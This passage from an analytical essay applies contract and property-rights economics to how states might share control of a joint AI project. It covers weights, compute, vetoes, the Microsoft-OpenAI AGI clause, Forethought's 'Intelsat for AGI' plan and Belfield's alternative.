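B's fallback of 25 assumes that its copy is up to date. If the partnership breaks down, B's copy stops being updated, while A, which has most of the chips and the researchers, can train a successor. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, describes open models consistently catching up with the frontier within months. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that a capability becomes cheaper to reproduce once somebody has demonstrated it. If so, B's old copy will soon be worth little more than a model anyone can download.

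In the example, the copy adds 20 to B's fallback. If this advantage halves every six months, it is 5 after a year, and B's fallback is 10. A's successor no longer has to compete with B's copy, so A's fallback is 70 again. If the members reopened talks then, B would get 20, well below its stand-alone value and only slightly more than if it had never had a copy.

How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. A model that reads hospital scans well does not get worse when A has a better one, and B can keep using it as long as it has chips and a few competent engineers. But a model for defending computer networks loses much of its value once attackers have something stronger.

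A treaty could promise B every new version, but A could break that promise in a dispute, just when B needed the new version most. B would be safer with a site in the training run, because its copy would then be almost as recent as A's if the two fell out. That copy might still be unfinished. Google's method covers the long first stage of training, and A could carry out the later stages, which make a model useful and set its limits, at its own site. B would then have to finish the work with whatever researchers remained after its laboratory closed.

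## Control that shifts on a trigger, an option or a draw

The arrangements so far fix each member's rights on the day of signing. A treaty can also let ownership change later, when an agreed event occurs, a member uses a right to buy or sell, or lots are drawn. Such clauses appeal to a member in B's position because they can promise it control when it most needs it and leave A in charge the rest of the time.

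### Triggers

*An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) studies an entrepreneur who has a project but no money and an investor who has the money. The investor cares only about income, while the entrepreneur also values things that can't be paid out as money, such as seeing her idea succeed.

Suppose the investor puts up 100 and receives all the income. The project is equally likely to go well or badly, and somebody must then decide whether to continue or sell it. The figures do not come from the paper.

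| Project and decision | Income | Her private benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes well, continue | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Goes well, sell | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| Goes badly, continue | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Goes badly, sell | 90 | 0 | 90 |

If the investor always decides, he sells even when the project is going well, which wastes 20. The entrepreneur would like to pay him to continue, but she has no money. If she always decides, he has to pay her to sell a failing project. With an equal split of the gain, he keeps only 60 of the 90 from the sale, so his average return is 85 and he will not invest 100. Giving him control only if the project goes badly solves both problems. The project continues when it is going well and is sold when it is failing, and he receives 110 in the first case and 90 in the second, an average of 100.

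Ordinary debt shifts control on a trigger. Shareholders make the decisions while a company is solvent, and creditors acquire decision rights if it defaults (Hart, 2001, *Financial Contracting*). A missed payment is a good trigger because a court can easily check whether the money arrived.

According to Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, Aghion and Bolton at first attributed the conflict between entrepreneurs and investors to differences of opinion. Entrepreneurs tend to be more optimistic than investors, especially when a venture is doing well, so they most want to stay in charge then. Other economists disliked this assumption, and the published version uses private benefits instead. Bolton adds that a later study of venture capital contracts found clauses consistent with the theory. However, *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*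 (Vauhkonen 2002), a short comment on Aghion and Bolton's paper, shows that their result holds only under an additional condition.

The theory suits an AI project because shifting control helps when one side cannot afford to pay the other. If A cannot pay B the 12.5 it needs upfront, A can instead offer B control in certain circumstances.

Suppose A owns everything, but a third country stores an encrypted, regularly updated copy of the weights and must give B the key if A cuts off B's service for 30 days. A can no longer shut B out for that long without giving it a working model. In the illustrative example, the fallbacks become 60 for A and 25 for B, the same as if both members held copies, and B's share rises from 17.5 to 32.5. Until the key is released, only A can run the model, so a thief has fewer places to attack than if both members held working copies.

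B also has to trust the third country, which A may put under pressure. If *r* is the probability that it would release the key when it should, then

*B's share = 17.5 + 15 × r*

B reaches its stand-alone value of 30 only if *r* is at least about 0.83.

Choosing the signal is harder. Avoiding the trigger is worth 15 to A, and setting it off is worth 15 to B, so a signal is safe only if faking it would cost either of them more than 15. A could avoid the trigger by restoring the service for an hour on the twenty-ninth day, or by keeping it running too slowly to be useful. A better clause would count the chip-hours that B receives over several months and have both members keep records.

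Even an accurate count cannot show why the service stopped. If A switches off a model for six weeks because it is dangerous, the clause would give B the key to it. The treaty could exempt emergencies, but A could then call a dispute over money an emergency.

Triggers based on what a model can do are even easier to manipulate. The people who train the model usually know the most about its abilities, and they can choose easy or hard tests or postpone testing until after a negotiation. If A would lose control once the model crossed a threshold, A has a reason not to find out that it has.

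### The right to sell

Under a mutual veto, each member keeps only half of the value its know-how adds, so the theory usually rejects joint ownership. *Two Remarks on the Property-Rights Literature* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) argues that adding a right to sell reverses this conclusion.

Suppose that A and B are equally skilled and that their joint assets are worth 100 before either does any extra work. Each can add up to 10 by training its staff. Adding *x* costs *x*²/20, so it is efficient for each to add the full 10 at a cost of 5. A member that owned the assets could use its own staff's skills alone, but not its partner's. (These illustrative figures describe a simpler case than the main example.) Maskin and Tirole's contract then works as follows:

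1. A and B own the assets jointly, with a veto each, and register the contract with a court.
2. Each decides how much to invest, and each can see what the other has done.
3. A coin toss selects one member, which may sell its half to the other for 55. This is half of the 110 that the other could make alone if it had invested fully.
4. If the selected member sells, the buyer must also pay a tax to the public.
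5. Whoever now owns the assets, the members bargain over working together and split the gains equally.

If both have added 10, cooperation is worth 120 and each gets 60 without a sale. Suppose the coin selects A. A would get 55 by selling, plus half of the 10 that its skills add to B's business, for the same total of 60. A therefore has no reason to sell.

Now suppose B has added only 6. Cooperation is worth 116, so A would get 58 if it kept its half, but it still gets 60 if it sells. A therefore sells, leaving B with 56 minus the tax. In this example, a tax of 1.25 is enough to make underinvesting unprofitable for B. A faces the same threat from B, so both members invest fully, and neither sells or pays the tax.

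Maskin and Tirole consider Hart's objection that the members can renegotiate. When A is about to sell, the members could agree to skip the sale and share the tax they save. Maskin and Tirole answer that B would still lose half of the tax, so doubling it to 2.5 restores B's incentive to invest. They also think the members are unlikely to collude with the tax's recipients, a large and anonymous public. This last argument is weaker for an agreement between states, because the recipient would probably be another government or an international fund, which A could approach directly.

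Maskin and Tirole show that if the contract has no outside recipient, each member can keep at most three-quarters of the value they add, which is still better than half. They admit that such taxes are rare in practice, and suggest that people may fear paying a large sum by mistake.

The same paper contains a stronger defence of simple ownership. Suppose a machine could make any of thousands of products, but only one will be worth making and nobody knows in advance which. Maskin and Tirole find that as the number of products grows, no contract can do better than naming an owner, provided the parties are risk-neutral and always free to renegotiate. A general-purpose AI is similar because nobody can list its uses beforehand, so an elaborate menu of prices may add little once the right owner is chosen.

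However, the first contract can influence how the parties renegotiate. *Renegotiation Design With Unverifiable Information* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey, 1994) shows that the contract can specify what happens if renegotiation fails, and can give one side all the bargaining power by penalising delay. One method is a deposit that is returned without interest. If A left a large deposit with a third country, A would lose interest each month that it held out. If this gave B all the bargaining power, A would receive only its fallback of 70 and B would get the remaining 30, even though A owned everything.

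A much simpler right would let B leave the project at any time and collect 12.5 from A. This raises B's fallback to 17.5 and lowers A's to 57.5, so B's share is 30. It has the same effect as a payment of 12.5 in advance, but A does not have to raise the cash before the model exists. However, B would be relying on A's promise after closing its laboratory. As with a payment in advance, 12.5 could turn out to be too low if the project were worth more than expected.

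### The right to buy

A right to buy becomes more valuable when the project succeeds. *A mechanism-design approach to property rights* (Dworczak and Muir, 2023) studies what rights a party should have when the designer can choose almost any menu of rights. In the model, an agent decides whether to make an investment that is likely to increase the value it gets from a resource. A principal later sets the terms of trade without knowing that value. The agent's rights limit how harsh these terms can be, since it can always use a right from its menu instead.

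They find that the best menu has at most two rights, one of which is an option to own. This option lets the agent take control at a price set in advance. If the price is zero, the option amounts to ordinary ownership, and if the price is very high, the option is worthless.

Suppose B uses some of the project's chips to read hospital scans, and the chips' best alternative use is worth 20. B may keep the chips each year by paying 20. It pays if its use is worth 28, and gives them up if its use is worth only 12, since somebody else can then use them better. With a free and permanent right, B would keep the chips in both cases, and the project would have to buy them back from a member with a strong reason to exaggerate their value. With no right, B might have to pay nearly 28 when its use is worth 28, so it would have less reason to adapt its hospitals to the model. One of Dworczak and Muir's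 applications is radio spectrum licences, which they find should usually be leases that the holder can renew at a price set in advance.

The menu needs a second right only if the investment is expensive. If the investment is verifiable in a contract, the second right is a cash payment for making it. If it isn't, the second right is, under some further conditions, free control over a fraction of the resource. Moving a country's hospitals onto a joint model is easy to verify, so B might receive both a payment for doing that and the option to keep its chips.

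Dworczak and Muir consider only one agent, so their result does not show how to divide rights among several members. They also assume that the principal sets the terms even if the agent owns the resource outright. That assumption fits a regulator dealing with a company, and it may fit a large member dealing with a small one. An option protects B only if the treaty sets a price B can afford and A hands over what B has bought.

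### Drawing lots

Hart and Moore also allow the parties to assign ownership at random. Suppose again that A and B are equally skilled, that they invest only in know-how, and that a coin toss after they have invested decides who owns everything. The winner keeps all of the value its own work adds and the loser keeps half, so each can expect

*½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾*

of what it adds, compared with two-thirds if an outsider had the casting vote.

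With the same effort costs as in the earlier comparison of vetoes and sole ownership, the best possible total is 1. Here an owner can use all of its own know-how without its partner.

| Rule (illustrative, know-how only) | The two members keep | Total after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual veto | ½ and ½ | 0.75 |
| One member owns everything | 1 and ½ | 0.875 |
| Outsider has the casting vote | ⅔ and ⅔ | 0.889 |
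| Coin toss after investing | ¾ and ¾ | 0.938 |

The members must invest before they toss the coin. If they toss it first, they have a sole owner, and the loser invests knowing it will not have control. The coin toss also has no advantage over a veto if all the effort stays in the weights. The winner would then keep everything its work added and the loser nothing, so each member would expect to keep half, as under a veto.

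In the main example, B receives 17.5 if A owns everything and 60 if B does, so deciding ownership by a fair coin toss gives B 38.75 on average and A 61.25. Both do better than they would alone, without any advance payment. Even a 30% chance of winning would bring B's average up to its stand-alone value.

Maskin and Tirole say that random ownership "sounds far-fetched in practice", though they see little theoretical reason to exclude it. Governments accept chance in small matters. The UN Secretary-General, for example, draws lots each year to decide which country takes the first seat in the General Assembly. But a government would find it much harder to tell its voters that it had lost control of its most powerful technology on a coin toss. The model also assumes risk neutrality, which governments often lack.

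The members could reduce this risk by keeping a mutual veto and tossing the coin only if talks fail. A's average fallback would then be 45, halfway between 70 and 20, and B's would be 22.5, halfway between 40 and 5. An agreement adds 32.5, so the shares are again 61.25 and 38.75. Each member keeps three-quarters of what its know-how adds, as before.

This seems to be the version states are most likely to accept, but it still depends on the loser giving up the assets. If the data centre is in A's territory and A loses, A would get 20 by handing over control but could make 70 by keeping it. A draw is therefore most credible for something the loser cannot keep, such as a key that a third country stores.

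### The AGI clause

The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI is a good test of a trigger because the companies tied one to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and later abandoned it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) records that when Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI itself.

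This follows Aghion and Bolton's pattern quite closely. OpenAI needed money and had a mission it valued for reasons other than income. It shared its technology with the investor in ordinary circumstances but reserved control for the case where the project succeeded far beyond expectations, which was also when the two were most likely to disagree about what to do.

The signal was poor, however. Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide that AGI had arrived, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration. Willison cites a report that the companies' 2023 agreement instead used a financial test, under which OpenAI's systems had to be capable of earning its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total. Profits are easier to check than intelligence, but people can still disagree about whether a system is capable of earning them.

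Microsoft was also under some limit on developing AGI by itself. The companies have not published the old wording, but they said in an October 2025 statement that Microsoft "can now" pursue AGI alone or with others. Much like B, Microsoft had restricted its own programme and relied on a partner that could end its rights to the technology just as they became most valuable. But Microsoft was far stronger than B, since it owned the data centres that OpenAI needed and could enforce its contract in court.

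The new agreement, which OpenAI and Microsoft announced on 28 October (OpenAI, 2025), greatly weakened the trigger. An independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032, whether or not AGI arrived. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end once the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 at the latest, but it could keep using model weights through 2032 because they are not counted among those methods. Verification would also end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue.

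The panel was a sensible protection for Microsoft, because OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early and the panel could stop it from doing so. The announcement mentions no way for Microsoft or the panel to start the process, so the arrangement would have done little if OpenAI had preferred to wait. If A stood to lose control when a model passed some threshold, A would want to put off declaring that it had, and B would need protection against delay instead.

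Microsoft gained most from these changes to the trigger, and its new freedom to develop AGI gave it a better alternative to relying on OpenAI. It could also use OpenAI's technology to develop AGI, but any models it built this way before AGI was declared had to stay under a limit on computing power. OpenAI gained alternatives too, because Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI could also now develop some products with other companies and release the weights of certain models. In return, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

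The companies renegotiated because OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose), not because AGI had arrived. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*, OpenAI could have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not converted by the end of the year. Microsoft used this urgent need for its approval to improve the older terms. A country that hoped to improve a bad treaty later would need a similar power of approval.

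OpenAI then built up its alternatives to Microsoft. It had already arranged to use Google's cloud. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Amazon distribute its platform for AI agents, and that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft indicated that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action. That month, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged.

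Two months later, the two companies dropped the trigger. Under the terms Microsoft published on 27 April 2026, it keeps its licence through 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they normally appear first on Microsoft's. OpenAI's revenue-share payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and the rest of the text supports this reading, since nothing in it depends on AGI any more.

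OpenAI gained more bargaining power this time, because it can now sell through Microsoft's rivals. Microsoft gained security, because a declaration of AGI can no longer stop its income from the revenue share. Microsoft also no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and it keeps the stake of about 27% it received in 2025, which gives it a claim on OpenAI's profits whatever happens to the licence.

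The companies do not appear to have amended the agreement since, but Microsoft has continued to strengthen its fallback. By June it had frontier models of its own, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026). *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in October he told staff one of these models was better than OpenAI's and had needed a quarter of the computing power. But OpenAI still brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to September, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

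Fixed dates and a cap on payments have therefore replaced the trigger. Neither company can manipulate the dates, and they no longer need to agree on what AGI means. But the dates stay the same however powerful the models become. When the licence expires at the end of 2032, Microsoft can fall back on its own models. If B accepted a licence with the same end date and had not rebuilt its laboratory, it would have to negotiate a new licence with a fallback of 5.

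## The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal tested asset by asset

Plans for a joint AI project rarely specify who would control the weights, the compute and the deployment decisions. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) covers all three and includes a draft treaty. The paper describes its plan, known as "Intelsat for AGI", as work in progress, with no further development intended and many details likely to be wrong. But a country in B's position would need to check those details before closing its own programme.

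The plan has nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries and companies could join later. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build artificial general intelligence, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

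The draft treaty would bar members from training frontier models outside the project if training takes more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, unless the project approves the run and can check that the model will not learn to automate much of AI research. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected runs of about that size to cost roughly $1 billion and to fall between the models of 2025 and 2028. B could therefore keep a laboratory, but the laboratory would fall further behind the project every year unless the project raised the limit.

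### The original Intelsat

Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964 under an interim agreement. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, and a cap on the votes of later members kept its share from falling below 50.5%. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had created for the purpose, managed the system.

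The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets out Intelsat's original terms. Members jointly owned the satellites in proportion to what each had paid, and voted in the same proportion. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the budget and the type of satellite, needed 12.5 percentage points of votes on top of the largest member's. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without a decision. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them, so the European members could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

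The permanent agreement, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT" (1971)*, came into force in 1973 and greatly reduced American control. Intelsat now owned the satellites, each member's investment share followed its use of them, and no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors who had two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, however few votes they had. The United States could therefore block a decision only if three other governors joined it. COMSAT also lost its management role after a transition that lasted until 1979.

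Forethought explains that the United States accepted this because it wanted a quick agreement and cared most about the early decisions. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for a better deal at the second negotiation. The draft AGI treaty is also interim, and its members would have to replace it within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But by then the United States might be further ahead in AI than when it signed, and B would have spent years without a frontier laboratory. The timing also depends partly on someone declaring that AGI has arrived, a kind of trigger that Microsoft and OpenAI abandoned.

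Owning a share of the satellites also gave the Europeans no control over the rockets. France and Germany designed two satellites called Symphonie to compete with Intelsat, but needed NASA to launch them. According to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, NASA's contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian uses. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1*, a rocket maker's account of its own history, says this condition persuaded ten European countries to build their own launcher in 1973. The Europeans could respond this way because they had never promised not to build rockets, whereas B would have promised not to train frontier models.

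### Deployment decisions

Forethought's plan allocates votes by equity in the project. The United States gets 52%, and the other eight founders get 15% between them, or just under 2% each on average. The plan reserves 10% for countries in good standing, which include countries outside the project that have agreed not to train frontier models. The remaining 23% is for sale in stages to later members. Companies can buy some of it, but their shares carry no votes.

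A simple majority settles ordinary decisions, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits go into the model, when to deploy it and whether to release the weights.

The United States can always block a major decision, because the other members never have more than 48% of the votes. Any four founders can also block one, because only five would be left to approve it. Four average founders together hold 7.5% of the equity, so this is a strong right for small countries that can agree. B would need three allies to use it.

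It is less clear who can pass a major decision, because the plan does not specify whether shares without votes count towards the total. If they do not, the American share of the votes depends on who owns the rest:

| Who holds the other shares | US share of the votes | Extra votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all of them, with votes | 52% | 14.7 points |
| Companies hold the 23% that is for sale | 67.5% | None |
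| As above, and the reserved 10% has no votes either | 77.6% | None |

The second row also describes the project's first day, before it has sold any of the 23%. In the last two rows, the United States alone has more than two-thirds of the votes, and only the need for five other founders restrains it. The draft treaty in the plan's appendix leaves out the founders' condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If the members signed that version, the United States might be able to amend the treaty by itself.

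If a major decision instead requires two-thirds of all the equity, sold or unsold, the nine founders' combined 67% is barely enough. Almost any one founder could then block the decision until other countries bought voting shares, unless the reserved shares carried votes. Whether B starts with a veto or with almost no power therefore depends on the vote-counting rule.

If the United States and any five other founders always have enough votes, the Shapley value, a measure of voting power, gives the United States four-ninths of the power, because it completes a winning group whenever it is the sixth founder or later to join. Each of the others has 5/72, or about 7%. That is more than three times an average founder's share of the equity, but such a founder still has little reason to improve the weights, because it can expect to keep only about 7% of any value that the others could use without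 it.

These figures apply only to the decisions on the treaty's list. The list omits training a successor model, dividing the compute among members and setting the price of access, so the United States would decide these alone. In Grossman, Hart and Moore's sense, the United States would therefore own the project, and the other founders would hold a few specific rights.

This is deliberate. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over relatively few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. That should make the plan less bureaucratic and easier for Washington to accept. The disadvantage is for B, because a list written before the harvest is unlikely to include B's sunflowers.

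The United States might also decide alone where to set the limit, now 10²⁷, and which members may train models above it. The treaty leaves both decisions to the project. Neither is on the list of major decisions, but enforcement is, and they might count as enforcement. If they don't, an American company could receive permission that B's laboratory did not.

A similar gap concerns the AI's constitution, the written principles that govern its behavior. Limits on its content are a major decision, but someone also has to interpret it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the most obvious approach is to give the project's governing board final authority where the constitution is unclear.

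B could reduce these risks by asking for a neutral way to decide what counts as major, like the one in the 1971 Intelsat agreement. There, the board's chairman decided whether a question was substantive or procedural, and two-thirds of the governors present, with one vote each, could overrule the chairman. Forethought's draft has no such rule, so a majority vote would presumably settle the matter, and the United States has a majority of the votes.

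### Weights

The plan would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the founders, so that any six of them, but no fewer, could open the weights together. Secret sharing makes this possible for a stored file. The safeguard is mainly meant to protect against the United States trying to take full control after the project has built AGI.

The protection is strong on paper. The United States has 52% of the votes but holds only one of the nine parts, and any six founders together can open the weights. The United States therefore needs five other founders to open them, while the other eight can do so without it.

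The lock therefore does not match the voting rule. Suppose the United States vetoes a release of the weights that every other founder supports. The others can still open the weights and publish them, and nobody could then undo the release. The American veto therefore works only if the others respect the treaty. The author's main concern is that the United States might break the agreement, but the keys also make it easier for the others to break it.

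Votes and keys support each other when founders want to block a deployment. If four founders refuse to approve it, they can also refuse to supply their parts of the key, so they do not need a court to enforce their block, at least for weights that are still locked.

But the project cannot keep the weights locked. Every data centre that serves users has to load them onto its chips, and a training run changes them continually for months. Half of the compute is in the United States, so a working copy would be on American soil almost all the time. Chips that hide the weights from the chips' owner could partly protect that copy, but the other founders would have to trust American chips in American buildings. The founders' consent would then matter mainly when the project first loaded a model.

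The same gap could help B. If B hosts one of the project's data centres and the model runs there, B's engineers may also be able to keep a copy without asking five other founders. The plan would then work much like distributed ownership of complete copies, which are hard to shut down, even though it is meant to have a lock that needs six keys.

### Compute

The plan puts half of the project's compute in the United States and half in the eight other founding countries. An even split among those eight would give each about 6% of the total. Every data centre would have a shut-off switch available to the leaders of all nine countries.

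The most natural reading is that any founder can use a switch without asking the others, which would give each founder a veto over running the model. The veto would not include a right to approve particular uses, but a founder could threaten to shut everything down unless the others changed a price or a policy.

Hart and Moore's theory allows at most one veto over an asset, and the switches would create nine. They would also undo much of the voting rule, because the United States could win an ordinary vote with its 52% and New Zealand could then stop the data centres. If each founder independently had a 10% chance of using its switch in a false alarm, at least one of the nine would do so in 61% of false alarms. The treaty could instead require four founders to act together, the number that can block a major decision under the main plan. This would prevent most accidental shutdowns and most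 hold-up by a single member, although B would lose a powerful threat of its own.

The author doubts that the United States would accept the switches. A footnote describes a milder version, in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy those chips if it thought the others were breaking the agreement. B could then remove perhaps 6% of the compute, which would hardly stop a project that could buy more chips.

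A switch protects the other founders only while the model cannot run anywhere else. The United States has far more compute than the project would put there, because American companies own large data centres. Over a 10-gigabit connection, a copy of an 800-gigabyte model could leave a data centre in about eleven minutes. If the United States moved a copy to a commercial data centre before breaking with its partners, their switches would stop the project's machines but not the American copy. Using the switches might then do more harm to B's hospitals than to the United States.

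The host also controls the building. American police could keep foreign officials away from a physical switch, and technicians could disconnect a remote one. Chips that stopped working unless they kept receiving permission would be harder to defeat. Belfield describes one such processor, which needs a regularly renewed digital certificate, and a related method under which chips start a training run only after several parties approve it. He proposes them for controlling the spread of chips, but the founders could use them here. Both would take years to develop.

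### If the United States leaves with its half

The plan gives different groups control over different things:

| What the group wants to do | Who can go ahead | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Make an ordinary decision | The US alone | The US alone |
| Make a major decision | The US and five other founders, with enough votes | The US, or any four founders |
| Open the stored weights | Any six founders | Any four founders |
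| Keep the data centres running | The hosts, once the weights are open | Any one founder, if the switches work |

These rights protect B best together. The keys prevent the United States from opening a stored model alone, and the data centres in other countries give the remaining founders somewhere to run it. The eight founders need both to use the model, because they could not open the weights without their keys or do much with them without the data centres.

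Suppose, in the illustrative example, that A is the United States and B is a founder that closed its programme. If they fall out, A keeps its half of the compute. A can make 70 with a working copy of the weights, or 60 if the other founders are also running the model and competing with it. Without the weights it can make 35. B can make 25 if it and at least five other founders open the weights and run them on the remaining half of the compute, and 5 if they do not. The original bargaining rule then gives B these shares of the 100:

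| B's share (illustrative) | Five other founders would help B open the weights | They would not |
|---|---|---|
| The US has a working copy | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| The US has no working copy | 45 | 35 |

In the model, B's stand-alone value is 30, so it loses by joining only if the lock is weak and the other founders are unreliable. This is a strength of the plan.

The lock is probably the weaker of the two, because the model will have been running in the United States. If A is certain to have a copy, B needs at least an 83% chance that five other founders would join it. The United States could prevent this by persuading three of the eight to withhold their parts. Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, which Belfield gives as a reason to doubt that allies could build a rival project without it. If both gave in, the United States would need to persuade only one more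 founder.

The example also leaves out what would happen over time. The remaining founders would have half of the project's chips, much more than most of them could assemble now, but the companies that built the model would probably be American. The United States would keep those companies' engineers and its own commercial data centres, and could start on a successor. In practice, B would be free of the training ban but would have few people left who had trained a frontier model.

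Founders that supply chip-making equipment would be in a better position. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that nobody can currently replace, so the Netherlands could respond to a break-up by withholding them. The Netherlands would still control what it contributed, whereas B contributed largely by closing something. Taiwan's TSMC is just as important to the supply chain, but the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later, so the other founders could not count on TSMC's support.

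The draft treaty has no rule for leaving, either. Under the 1964 Intelsat agreement, a member could withdraw on three months' notice, after settling what it owed. B would need more than that, such as a right to take a current copy of the weights, a share of the compute and permission to resume training.

### Reasons and objections

The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal calls for a project that has at least a temporary monopoly on building AGI and that no single country controls. A monopoly would let the developers slow down during the most dangerous stage, even if only for a few months. Several democracies would be less likely than one to use the technology to create a dictatorship, because each would fear the others and insist on checks.

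The large American share is meant to make the proposal feasible. The author argues that the realistic alternative is an AI under American control, whether a company or the government builds it, so other countries would do better with limited influence than with none. This argument is fair for a country with no programme of its own, whose stand-alone value is low, but weaker for B, which has something to lose by joining.

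The author also thinks the allies should form a coalition before they approach Washington, so they can bargain together. They could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or to build their own AI. This is also good advice under property-rights theory, provided B asks for its payment or exit right while its programme is still running.

One critic objected that the plan would create a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes, which he thought would hold 67% of the votes. That figure is the combined share of all nine founders, and the Five Eyes are one founder short of the six needed for a major decision. Still, a country outside the founding group has good reason to share the concern. It could buy shares and vote, but it would have no key and no switch, and its vote would never change the result on ordinary matters. Another critic pointed to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal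 for international control of atomic energy, which he thought failed because the race had already begun.

The author also has doubts, including about bureaucracy and whether the project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. He has become less convinced that such a project is desirable since he first wrote the plan, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe. Forethought's earlier study of Intelsat left open whether members could enforce their commitments once one of them had gained a decisive advantage.

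### Belfield's alternative

Belfield's proposed partnership of the United States, its allies and leading AI companies would give the allies fewer guarantees. He thinks voting would risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so the American government would probably make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others. Allies would negotiate terms before joining, and could object later or withdraw at any time.

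| | Forethought's plan | Belfield's partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment decisions | US decides ordinary matters, and needs five other founders for major ones | US decides, after notifying or consulting allies |
| Weights | Encrypted, with parts held by nine founders | Access from a central service, or copies for licensed bodies in member countries |
| Compute | Half in the US, with switches for every founder | Project clusters in the US, under American security |
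| Outside training | Banned above a limit | No ban, but the project gets the best chips first |

His comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads and gets the aircraft's capabilities first. Partners belong to tiers that reflect how much they pay, and their tier affects how much technology they receive and how soon. He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

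In property-rights terms, this is sole ownership by A. If B only gets access through a central service, its share in the example is 17.5 and it needs a payment of 12.5 to join. B could withdraw, but threatening to leave gives it little leverage once it has no programme to return to. Belfield's point about leverage applies much better to allies that supply chips or energy, because they can take these elsewhere.

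However, Belfield's partnership could be safer for B than Forethought's plan if it licensed copies of the model. A public agency in B's capital might hold the complete weights, adapt them to local needs and run them on chips in B's territory. B would then have a fallback of about 25 without needing help from five other governments, and its share would be 32.5. The United States would have to trust the security of every licensed body, and Belfield wants inspectors to prevent copying and dangerous modifications. If the United States could also switch off B's chips remotely, B's fallback would again be close to 5.

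Belfield would let B train its own models. But if the project had first claim on the most advanced chips, or eventually an exclusive claim, B's laboratory would fall behind. Because B would never have to sign a promise to stop training, it might not notice what it was giving up, and it would have no obvious moment to demand payment.
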